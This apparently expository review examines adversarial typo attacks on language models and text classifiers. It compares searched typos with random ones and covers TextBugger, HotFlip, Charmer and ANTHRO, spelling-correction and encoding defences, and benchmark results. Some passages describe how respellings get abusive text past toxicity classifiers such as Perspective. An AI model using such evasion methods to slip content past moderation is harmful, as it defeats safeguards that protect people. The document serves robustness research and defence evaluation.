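Identical texts score 1, but a long text can score close to 1 even if the altered word was essential. A very simple encoder might give every word its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and add them up. If one of *n* different words becomes an unknown string, the score is then (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.8 for five words, 0.95 for 20 and 0.995 for 200, whether the altered word was "the" or "not".

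Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Li and colleagues observed a similar effect. On some of the platforms they attacked, TextBugger changed more words in longer texts, yet the similarity scores did not fall. They explain that longer texts contain more meaning, so each altered word affects the score less.

Scores can also be too low. An encoder is a language model too, so a typo that people easily read past may disrupt it as much as it disrupts the model under attack. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can't follow the text.

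Abad Rocamora and colleagues report similarity scores for several attacks on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. The table lists these scores alongside the share of altered texts that readers labelled correctly in studies by Dyrmishi and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues.

| Attack | What it changes | Average edit distance | Similarity score | Correct labels from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
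| BAE | Words | 10.1 | 0.83 | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 12.2 | 0.87 | 71.1% |
| TextFooler | Words | 17.2 | 0.82 | 85.9% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Characters | 2.2 | 0.85 | 96% (48 of 50) |

TextFooler has the lowest similarity score of the three word attacks, but readers understood its texts best. BAE scores almost the same as the typo attack, yet readers did little better than chance on its texts. This comparison is rough because the scores and the labels come from different texts, and the versions of the attacks may differ, but it gives no reason to trust a difference of a few hundredths in similarity score. Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that automatic similarity measures are poor substitutes for human judgment.

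An attack's own rules can also inflate its score. TextBugger rejects any text that scores 0.8 or lower, so its successful texts all score above 0.8, whether or not people can understand them.

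## How much more damage does a searched typo do than a random one?

Suppose a sentence allows 300 different one-character edits, and each has a 1% chance of making the model answer wrongly, independently of the others. One random typo then causes an error 1% of the time. An attacker who can try all 300 fails only if every one of them is harmless, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

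The model and the permitted typos are the same in both cases. The attacker does 95 times better only because, by searching, it can keep trying typos until something works.

### Harmful typos cluster

The 95% figure depends heavily on the assumption that edits are independent, and real edits are not. Misspellings of the same word tend to succeed or fail together. If a classifier relies on the word "awful" to recognise a bad review, many misspellings of "awful" may change its answer, while no misspelling of "the" will. The number of single typos that change the answer may also vary from none to dozens between reviews, depending on how much probability the model gives its original answer.

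In each row below, one edit in 100 is harmful on average, but the harmful edits fall in different places. The numbers are invented.

| Where the harmful edits are | One random typo succeeds | Full search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three in every sentence | 1% | 100% |
| Anywhere, independently | 1% | 95% |
| In whole words: each sentence has ten words with 30 edits each, and a word's edits are all harmful or all harmless | 1% | About 10% |
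| In one fragile sentence out of ten, where each edit has a 10% chance | 1% | About 10% |
| In one sentence out of 100, where every edit is harmful | 1% | 1% |

If random typos make a model fail 1% of the time, a search for damaging typos could succeed anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time, so researchers have to measure the search success rate separately.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same arithmetic for language models that make repeated attempts at maths problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each of the 128 problems followed this formula, but the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly because a few problems had a tiny *p* and stayed unsolved after many attempts. A typo search probably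 slows down in a similar way, because the last sentences left to break would be the ones the model classifies most confidently.

Random and worst-case errors are more tightly linked in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) considered small colour images, each a list of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier has a 1% error rate under random noise of typical size 5.54, then a well-chosen change of size 0.23, more than 20 times smaller, is enough to cause an error. The neural networks they tested came close to this prediction. There is no such formula for typos, because an attacker can't change a letter partway into another.

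### Trying every keyboard slip

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, let each letter change only to one particular neighbour on an American keyboard, which left few enough possible edits that they could test every combination of up to three. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951. The longest sentence in their collection of film reviews had about 1.4 million versions.

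Researchers trained a small character-level network in four ways and measured its accuracy on clean text, on text with typos found by HotFlip, and on the most damaging permitted version of each text.

| Training | Clean | HotFlip search | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's typos added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
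| To give the same answer on every version | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

After ordinary training, up to three neighbouring-key slips could break 87% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. HotFlip found a harmful combination for only 54%. It missed "sern" for "seen" in the sentence above, which made the network classify a negative review as positive. This slip is easy to make because R is next to E. In the third row, HotFlip's typos hardly affected the retrained network, but the exhaustive search still broke about two-thirds of the network's correct answers, so testing a defence only with HotFlip can overstate how well it works.

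The last row shows that the gap can be small even when many typos are possible. Huang and colleagues trained this network with a method that computes limits on how far any permitted set of typos can move its output. It lost only about one point to the worst typos, but the training also lowered its score on clean text by more than five points. Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers, and they expect the limits to be looser in deeper ones.

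They don't report accuracy on random typos, but the second row shows that training on random typos barely helped against searched ones. Two other studies found similar results. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added random edits to their news classifier's training, HotFlip's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 95.6%, while adding HotFlip's own edits lowered it to 69.3%. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT further on reviews with one random edit each, and its accuracy under their one-edit attack fell slightly, from 45.8% to 41.0%. Random training examples mostly contain ordinary typos, so a model can learn to handle those and still fail on the rare ones that a search looks for.

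### How much depends on the word?

Sun and colleagues measured how much the location of typos affects BERT's accuracy on 872 film-review sentences. They allowed up to ten typos per sentence and compared the same three placements they had tested on human readers. Without typos, BERT's accuracy was 92.9%.

| Typos allowed | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
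| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most influential word cost 24 points, compared with 7 in a random word and 1 in the least influential. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for the first figure, without explaining the difference.)

The middle column may not show the effect of random typos. The published algorithm, which covers only words chosen by gradient, picks a word, lists possible typos for it and runs BERT on each one. It stops if a typo changes the answer, and otherwise is meant to keep the typo with the best score. Elsewhere in the paper, "random modification" could refer to the word or to the typo, but nothing suggests that Sun and colleagues stopped testing typos when they picked words at random. If they did not, the column shows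 searched typos in random words, and a truly random typo would do less than 7 points of damage.

Studies with a clearer random baseline find that random typos have small effects. Li and colleagues report that random edits had only a minor influence on toxic-comment classifiers, while TextBugger succeeded against one of them 92.3% of the time. Gan and colleagues report that four random typos lowered the average score of a more recent model, Mistral-7B, by 2.6 points on three sets of reasoning questions, while four searched typos lowered it by 11.9.

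With seven or more typos, changing random words did more damage than changing the most influential ones. The attack on influential words had run out of new words to change, so accuracy stayed at 53.0%, while random selection continued to add typos to other words. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker mix the two methods.

They also describe 53% as close to chance, since guessing between positive and negative would be right half the time. But accuracy can fall below chance, even to zero, when an attacker can keep trying typos until the answer is wrong. It had already fallen to 39.3% in the random column.

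When BERT had to answer questions by marking a phrase in a passage, a typo did a lot of damage wherever it fell. Sun and colleagues put one typo in each question and counted how often BERT marked exactly the right phrase:

| Location of the typo | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| No typo | 80.4% |
| Least influential word | 41.8% |
| Random word | 35.6% |
| Most influential word | 23.6% |

Even a typo in the least influential word lowered the score by 39 points. A likely reason is that a review classifier has only one wrong answer, so a typo must flip its verdict to cause an error, whereas a question-answering system can select any phrase in the passage, and even one extra word counts as an error.

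Typos chosen for one model also do much less harm to another. Sun and colleagues tested two older classifiers on typos selected for BERT. One typo per sentence lowered their scores by about 6 points each, compared with 23 for BERT. The older models may cope better with typos in general, but the result fits the counting argument, since a typo picked for its effect on BERT is closer to an ordinary typo for any other model.

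### Why word pieces give an attacker more options

Sun and colleagues searched the typos of one word at a time. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit in every eligible word. One edit cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a second cut it to 24.6%. The gap between Sun's 69.0% and Pruthi's 45.8% only roughly measures what the wider search adds, because the two teams permitted different edits and trained their own versions of BERT. Still, the large gap suggests that the word with the highest gradient is often not the one with the most harmful typo.

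Pruthi and colleagues ran the same attack on models that take in text in other forms:

| What the model receives | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words from a fixed dictionary | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

One edit broke about half of BERT's correct answers but only a quarter of a whole-word model's. One might expect the opposite, because part of a misspelled word often survives as a familiar piece in BERT's input.

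This happens because an attacker can produce more distinct inputs for some models than for others. A whole-word model replaces "beuatiful", "beatiful", "beautoful" and "beautxiful" with the same "unknown" token, so the four misspellings give the attacker only one input to try. BERT splits each misspelling into a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker has four chances to find one that changes the answer.

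Pruthi and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call sensitivity. If a sentence *s* has *n*(*s*) misspelled versions, and these give the classifier *u*(*s*) different inputs, then

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{u(s)}{n(s)}\right]$$

In the example, the sensitivity is 1/4 for the whole-word model and 1 for BERT.

They measured it for classifiers behind a spelling corrector, which tries to restore each word before the classifier receives it. In each sentence, they misspelled one random word in every permitted way. When the corrector left words it could not identify unchanged, 11.3% of the versions reached a whole-word classifier as different inputs, compared with 30.3% for classifiers that take characters or word pieces. For added letters alone, the figures were 0.8% and 19.2%.

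At those overall percentages, the 300 edits at the start would give a whole-word model about 34 different inputs and BERT about 91. If each input had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, a search would succeed 29% of the time against the whole-word model and 60% of the time against BERT. A typist who makes one mistake sends only one of these inputs, so an accidental typo would have a 1% chance of causing an error in either model, however many alternatives there are.

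A comparison of two correctors provides some evidence that the number of options open to the attacker matters. The first passed unfamiliar words to a second, more general corrector and got 6.9% of words wrong. The other replaced every unfamiliar word with "a" and got 10.6% wrong, but it left the attacker fewer different inputs to send to BERT. Under a one-edit attack, BERT's accuracy was 73.0% with the more accurate corrector and 75.0% with the less accurate one. The gap is small, but one would normally expect the less accurate corrector to do worse.

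The number of edits an attack can try also helps explain why studies disagree about which edits do the most damage. Pruthi and colleagues found that, with searched edits, BERT's accuracy fell to 64.1% for a swap, 59.2% for a dropped letter, 54.3% for a neighbouring key and 46.2% for an added letter. Sun and colleagues found that insertions did the least damage, since a change such as "apple" to "applee" may leave most of the word's pieces intact. But they allowed only likely keyboard slips, while Pruthi and colleagues let the attack add any letter, which gave it far more insertions to try.

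### Comparing human errors with artificial ones

Translation studies tested human errors, random typos and searched typos on the same system. Ebrahimi and colleagues report these BLEU scores for translating French into English:

| Errors in the French text | Words altered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.5 |
| Human errors | Roughly 40% | 19.2 |
| Neighbouring keys | Every word | 12.1 |
| Random edits | Nearly every word | 6.9 |
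| Gradient-chosen edits | Nearly every word | 5.4 |

Human errors appear to do the least damage, but they also affect far fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk used collections of real corrections to build a table of misspellings for each language. The French table covered about 65,000 words, the Czech one 6,000 and the German one 1,344, with two or three misspellings per word on average. They could misspell only the words in these tables, which made up 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

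In their own French tests, human errors lowered BLEU from 42.5 to 17.4, and neighbouring-key typos lowered it to 8.3. That is a drop of about 0.6 points for each 1% of words altered by human errors, and about 0.3 points for neighbouring-key typos. By this measure, a human error does nearly twice as much damage as a neighbouring-key typo, which reverses the ranking in the table.

The calculation is not fair either, because BLEU can't fall below zero. Once most of a translation is wrong, further typos have little left to spoil. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, varied the share of French words with human errors:

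| Words with a human error | BLEU | Points lost per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.6 | – |
| 3.3% | 37.3 | 0.68 |
| 13.5% | 30.5 | 0.68 |
| 53.7% | 11.5 | 0.52 |

The loss per misspelled word was steady at first but had shrunk by the time half the words were misspelled. A test that alters every word therefore understates the harm each typo would do alone. To compare human and artificial errors properly, a researcher would have to misspell the same words both ways.

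The second row of that table is also the closest to everyday typing. Someone who makes one error per 100 characters misspells about one word in 20. At a slightly lower rate, the French system lost only 2.3 points.

Human errors at the higher rate also hurt commercial systems. When Belinkov and Bisk submitted their French text to Google Translate, the errors lowered BLEU from 43.3 to 16.7. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker for each detected mistake raised it only to 21.4.

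### When random edits do almost as much damage

The last two rows of the French table are easier to compare because both conditions alter nearly every word. Random edits lowered the score by 30.7 points and gradient-chosen edits by 32.2, so random edits did 95% as much damage without any search. The proportion is almost the same for German and Czech.

The search did not help with every type of edit. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested one type at a time in a separate experiment, random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones in German and Czech. The search helped most with replacements, where it lowered the French score to 4.3, compared with 7.0 for random replacements. A word has only a few possible swaps but many possible replacements, so choosing well makes more difference for replacements.

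The letters that the typos introduce matter more. Neighbouring-key typos left the French score at 12.1, well above the 6.9 for random edits, possibly because the random edits had to produce strings outside the vocabulary, while a keyboard slip could produce a word the system knew. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that random typos that ignore the keyboard layout also reduce the performance of recent language models more, mainly in reasoning tasks.

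Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that general damage is a poor test of an attack on such a brittle system, and propose giving the attacker a specific goal. When the goal was to remove one chosen word from the translation, the search had a clear advantage. These are the average numbers of characters that successful attacks changed:

| Source language | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|
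| French | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| German | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Czech | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The random attacker needed about four times as many changes as the searching attacker in French and three and a half times as many in the other two languages. These ratios understate the advantage of searching, because the averages leave out failed attempts and the random attacker failed more often.

Searched typos also do more damage than random ones when a system can already handle random typos. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one French system on text with random edits. It scored 34.5 on clean text, 32.6 on text with random edits, and 13.6 on text with gradient-chosen edits. For this system, they added the gradient-chosen edits to text that already contained random ones, so some of the drop comes from having more typos per word. But a second round of random edits seems unlikely to lower the score by 19 points when the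 first lowered it by only 2.

Translation systems have since become much better at handling random typos, even without special training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared conventional systems from a collection called OPUS, each trained on one pair of languages, with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They measured quality with COMET, a program that scores translations. On clean text, the English-to-French scores were close, at 87.7 for OPUS and 88.8 for GPT-3.5. The researchers then added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words and estimated how many points each model would lose if every word contained one:

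| Typo in every word | OPUS | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 73 | 8 |
| Two letters swapped | 71 | 4 |
| Letter dropped | 64 | 7 |
| Letter doubled | 47 | 1 |

Size does not fully explain the improvement, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters responded very differently to swapped letters.

Peters and Martins did not test searched typos, but their results suggest that random edits do about as much damage as gradient-chosen ones only in older systems. Random typos in every word removed most of those systems' quality, so a search could do little further damage. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, keeps most of its quality with random typos in every word, so a search has far more room to do extra damage.

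## How much damage remains when only human-like typos are allowed?

The extra damage a search can do depends partly on which typos it may use. An attacker who can write "mooP" has more options than one limited to human-like typos such as "moos".

Studies of realistic typos make two different comparisons. Some keep the set of permitted typos fixed and compare searched typos with random ones. Others pick every typo at random and compare human-like typos with arbitrary ones. If *H* is a set of human-like typos and *U* is a wider set that includes strange ones, the two effects are

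$$\text{search effect}=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(H)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{search}}(H)$$

$$\text{realism effect}=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(H)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(U)$$

Here acc_avg is a model's accuracy on random typos from the set, and acc_search is its accuracy on the worst typos a search finds in that set. A large search effect means a human-like set still contains very harmful typos. A large realism effect means tests with arbitrary random typos exaggerate the harm of ordinary typing errors.

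### Searching among respellings that people have used

Le and colleagues tested their ANTHRO attack, which uses respellings from online text, on classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They tried to make each classifier accept abusive text as harmless. They attacked a version of BERT that ignores capitalization and a version of RoBERTa that does not. In some tests they put three filters in front of the classifier: one removed accents, one turned look-alike symbols back into letters, and one, NeuSpell, corrected spelling.

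| Target | Filters | TextBugger succeeds | ANTHRO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxic comments only | None | 76% | 72% |
| BERT, average of three tasks | None | 83% | 75% |
| BERT, average of three tasks | All three | 69% | 63% |
| RoBERTa, average of three tasks | None | 79% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, average of three tasks | All three | 64% | 84% |
| Both models, all tasks | All three | 66.3% | 73.7% |

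On BERT, ANTHRO was only slightly weaker than TextBugger, even though it uses only strings that people have written. Its overall lead in the last row comes entirely from RoBERTa. ANTHRO can change capitals, so "democRATs" is a new input for RoBERTa, while BERT receives it as "democrats". Le and colleagues point out that many commercial services also distinguish capitals from lowercase letters. But people rarely type such capitals by accident, so ANTHRO's lead is evidence more about deliberate respelling than about typing errors.

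The spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's average success by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Le and colleagues explain that correctors are designed for errors such as swapped letters and neighbouring-key substitutions, which TextBugger also uses, while human respellings vary more. ANTHRO also tries many respellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses.

These tests have no random baseline, so they can't measure the search effect. Le and colleagues came closer by replacing some of the words in 200 toxic comments with randomly chosen human respellings and submitting the comments to Google's Perspective service. Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they respelled 25% of a text and to 0.82 at 50%. Under a searched attack, it fell to 0.12. Precision usually means the share of flagged texts that are toxic, but since every comment was toxic,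 the figure is probably the share that Perspective still flagged.

The fall from 0.82 to 0.12 reflects more than search, because the searched attack could also use TextBugger's edits. On BERT with all three filters, adding those edits to ANTHRO's raised average success from 63% to 83%. But ANTHRO alone succeeded often enough against BERT and RoBERTa to suggest that much of Perspective's loss would remain without TextBugger's edits.

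### Searching among typing slips

Gan and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. Their random baseline draws from the same list of keyboard errors as their Adversarial Typo Attack, and both make four edits. They ran the test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, among other sets. These are the results for Mistral-7B, an open model:

| Typos in each question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7% |
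| Four random | 39.2% |
| One searched | 38.6% |
| Two searched | 35.4% |
| Four searched | 27.1% |
| Eight searched | 19.2% |

One typo chosen by search did slightly more damage than four chosen at random. With four typos, those chosen by search did 12.1 points more damage than random ones, although both came from a list of ordinary slips. On two broader sets of reasoning and exam questions, eight typos chosen by search lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.0% to 34.6% on one and from 54.6% to 42.7% on the other.

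Gan and colleagues attacked three other small models directly. For larger and closed models, they reused the typos they had found for Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Source of the typos | None | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Search on the model | 15.1% | 11.2% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Search on the model | 27.3% | 21.8% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
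| Gemma-7B | Search on the model | 39.9% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | Search on Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Search on Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Search on Mistral-7B | 72% | 68% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Search on Mistral-7B | 88% | 87% | 84% | 81% |

Four typos chosen for Mistral-7B lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 11.8 points, while four random typos lowered it by only 0.8. Sun and colleagues, however, found that typos chosen for BERT did much less harm to older classifiers. The attack on Mistral-7B may have carried over to Vicuna-33B because it changed words that any model needs to solve the problem. Nearly half of the edited words were nouns, and in the maths problems it often changed words such as "many", "each", "two" and "total". By contrast, when Gan and colleagues used DeepWordBug to misspell the task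 instructions instead of the question, accuracy barely changed.

If the choice of word explains most of the damage, random typos in the attacked words should do nearly as much harm. Gan and colleagues' baseline can't test this because it chooses both the word and the typo at random. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a more suitable design, though it tests GPT-2, a model from 2019, and replaces whole tokens instead of letters. For each token the gradient-guided attack replaces, the experiment also tries a random token in the same position. Doing the same with typos would separate the effect of the word from that of the misspelling.

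GPT-4 lost 7 points on maths with eight typos, and 4 points on each of the other two sets. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have little influence on a model whose comprehension is close to a person's. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they tested only 100 questions from each set and used the typos that most harmed Mistral-7B. Typos chosen to harm GPT-4 could do more damage.

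Realism also depends on the number of typos. One of Gan and colleagues' examples, a question about beef jerky, has about 180 characters. If a typist leaves one error per 100 characters and the errors are independent, about one in nine questions of this length would contain four or more typos, and fewer than one in 1,000 would contain eight or more. At the 2.3% rate of uncorrected errors in the mobile typing study, about one in 17 would contain eight or more. The results for one to four edits are therefore the most relevant to people typing on a keyboard.

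### Does a neighbouring key do less harm than an arbitrary letter?

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* directly measures how realism changes the damage from typos. Its set of simulated input errors, HIVE, includes one type of typo that replaces a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard and another that replaces it with an arbitrary letter. The two types match in how many words they alter and how many edits they make, and neither changes numbers. The researchers tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on six sets of maths, coding and multiple-choice questions.

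Typos that used neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.07 points on average, and those that used arbitrary letters lowered it by 3.61. Restricting typos to neighbouring keys therefore reduced the damage by about half a point, or 15%. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), but the test treats 25 combinations of model and question sample as independent. The models answered the same questions, so the true difference could easily be close to zero.

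The kind of slip made a bigger difference. The table gives the average loss as a share of each model's accuracy on clean questions.

| Simulated error | Example | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary letter | paper → pazer | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key | paper → paoer | 5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | sheets → sehets | 2.8% |
| Neighbouring key added | pad → pasd | 2.1% |
| Letter doubled | paper → papper | 1.4% |
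| Space left out | a week → aweek | 0.9% |

The four mildest errors keep every letter of the original word. In another test, where each type of edit changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. The paper attributes such differences to how many of the question's original tokens remain after the edit. Across 18 kinds of altered input, including simulated speech, the share of tokens preserved had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy.

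A test of human-like typos can therefore show mild or severe damage depending on its mix of errors. Grudin's beginners made mostly replacements, the most harmful kind in HIVE, while one of his professionals made mostly insertions. HIVE also has no error that simply drops a letter, the most common kind in one of the collections of human misspellings.

The number of misspelled words also mattered. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had an error, but on GSM8K it fell by 30 to 40 points when every word had one. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar. Someone who misspells one word in 20 would be well below the 12% level at which accuracy began to fall noticeably.

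### Why another test found a much larger difference

The evaluation of MulTypo, the generator that follows each language's keyboard layout, seems to show a far larger realism effect. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares it with unconstrained edits and with a collection of changes from Wikipedia's edit history. These are the scores of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on maths problems:

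| Words altered | Unconstrained edits | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

With 70% of the words altered, the model scored more than three times as high with MulTypo's typos as with unconstrained ones. Across five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of the 15 combinations and came between the other two typo sources in only 2. These figures do not support the paper's description of MulTypo's damage as generally lying between that of the other two.

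Part of the gap in maths may come from how the typo generators treat numbers. MulTypo never alters them, whether in digits or in words such as "three". The paper says that the unconstrained generator makes the same four edits without following the keyboard layout, but not whether it also leaves numbers unchanged. If it does not, it could turn "15 pencils" into "1k pencils", and the model could not recover the quantity. The paper acknowledges that the Wikipedia collection includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so some of the damage from that collection may come from changed questions rather than misspellings.

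The results for other tasks only partly fit this explanation. At the 10% rate, unconstrained edits did no more harm than MulTypo's in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a second comparison, using Qwen3-4B, the difference was statistically significant at every typo rate in both maths and reading comprehension, although numbers probably matter less in reading comprehension. MulTypo also never changes a word's first letter. If the unconstrained generator does, that could add to the gap in any task.

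HIVE leaves numbers unchanged in both of its conditions, and on GSM8K it found a gap of only 0.9 points between typos that use neighbouring keys and typos that use arbitrary letters. It used different models and typo rates, so its result can't be compared directly with MulTypo's. Still, the small gap is a reason to doubt that following the keyboard layout accounts for the 27-point gap in the bottom row of the table.

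MulTypo may also understate the damage from real typing. Swaps make up 28% of its typos, compared with 3% to 12.5% in the human collections described earlier, and swaps were fairly harmless in HIVE. A generator can include the right types of error and still get their proportions wrong. The five types simulated in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* cover 96.2% of the real errors in a large corpus, but the simulation may not produce each type as often as people do.

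With these reservations, MulTypo's results suggest modest losses in English. When 10% of the words had a typo, about twice the everyday rate assumed earlier, Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score and OLMo models lost 3.0%, while Gemma models did slightly better than on clean text. Losses were larger in other languages. Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali, and Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian. Larger models were often less sensitive to typos. Across all languages, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%.

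### What happens with models from 2026?

Published typo tests on 2026 models appear to use only random typos, so we don't know how much more damage a search for the most harmful typos would do. Results from the random tests also conflict. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in four sets of questions, either by replacing letters with neighbouring keys or by swapping letters. They tested several models, including GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released earlier that year.

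| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

These losses are large for random typos at a rate that HIVE's models mostly tolerated. The two studies also had different results for reasoning. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy when it reasoned at length before answering. In the HIVE study, which tested this on only 164 maths problems, reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's loss from neighbouring-key typos from 6.8 points to 1.8 and eliminated its loss from arbitrary letters.

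Changes to numbers could be responsible here too. Zhu and colleagues describe changing one random character in each selected word and mention no exception for numbers. They also report that number tokens dominate the failures on GSM8K. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, a valid number that makes the original answer wrong, and a model can't detect the mistake by reasoning. This would explain why swaps lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, while neighbouring-key typos lowered it only to 70.6%. In HIVE, which protects numbers, swaps did less damage than neighbouring-key typos.

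But altered numbers can't explain all the damage. Neighbouring-key typos also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 89.2% to 72.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks, where numbers are unlikely to matter much. The studies used different models and questions, and neither tested the other's typos.

Typos in numbers can change the correct answer. Leaving numbers unchanged avoids this, so any drop in performance comes from how the model handles misspelled words. But people also mistype numbers, and a wrong digit in a dose or a price can matter more than a misspelled word. A test of ordinary typing should include these errors, with separate results for them.

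Gan and colleagues published their altered questions so that researchers could test future models. Running them on a 2026 model would show whether the typos found in the earlier search still hurt performance, but finding that model's own weak points would require a new search.

### How one rule can make a defence look strong

The set of permitted typos also matters for defences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their Charmer attack on film reviews against the spelling corrector by Pruthi and colleagues and the robust encodings by Jones and colleagues. Robust encodings are meant to give a word and its likely misspellings the same code before the text reaches the classifier, so a typo that leaves the code unchanged can't affect the answer.

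The researchers who built these defences had tested them against attacks that follow five rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues first made Charmer obey all five, then dropped one rule at a time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Rule dropped | Spelling corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 74.6% | 0.96% |
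| Don't edit the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Don't change a word's last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Don't change a word's first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Edit only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Robust encodings stopped almost all attacks when every rule applied, but almost none when the rule about lower-case letters was removed. They also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%.

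The rules did little to protect a model with no defence. Charmer succeeded against ordinary BERT 96.7% of the time when it followed all five rules, with an average of 1.9 edits, and 100% of the time when it followed none, with an average of 1.5. Robust encodings work by neutralising the harmful typos that the rules still allow.

Most human slips fit the lower-case rule, since they replace, drop, add or swap ordinary letters. Exceptions include running words together, leaving out apostrophes, and hitting the semicolon beside L or the zero above O. Deliberate respellings, such as "democRATs" and "mor0ns", break the rule much more often.

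Charmer can also insert stray brackets and dollar signs, so the 98.09% figure doesn't measure the danger from human-like typos. A more relevant test would allow missing spaces, missing apostrophes and punctuation from neighbouring keys, but no other symbols.

The rules about first and last letters are a more serious problem for the defences, because ordinary typos break them. "Inspird" changes the last letter of "inspire", and people sometimes get the first letter wrong too. Charmer's success against robust encodings rises to at least 71.7% when either rule is dropped, even though it can still use only lower-case letters. Some of those edits will be unlikely slips, since the attack can use any lower-case letter, but the defence's near-perfect result clearly depends on excluding a kind of error that people make.

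Le and colleagues trained a classifier that receives only a code for how each word sounds. ANTHRO fooled it just 2% to 15% of the time, as expected, since ANTHRO looks for respellings with the same sound code as the original. When the attack could also use TextBugger's typos, it succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying. The combined attack succeeded less often against a version of BERT trained on human respellings from news comments, at 72% on toxic comments and 67% on cyberbullying.

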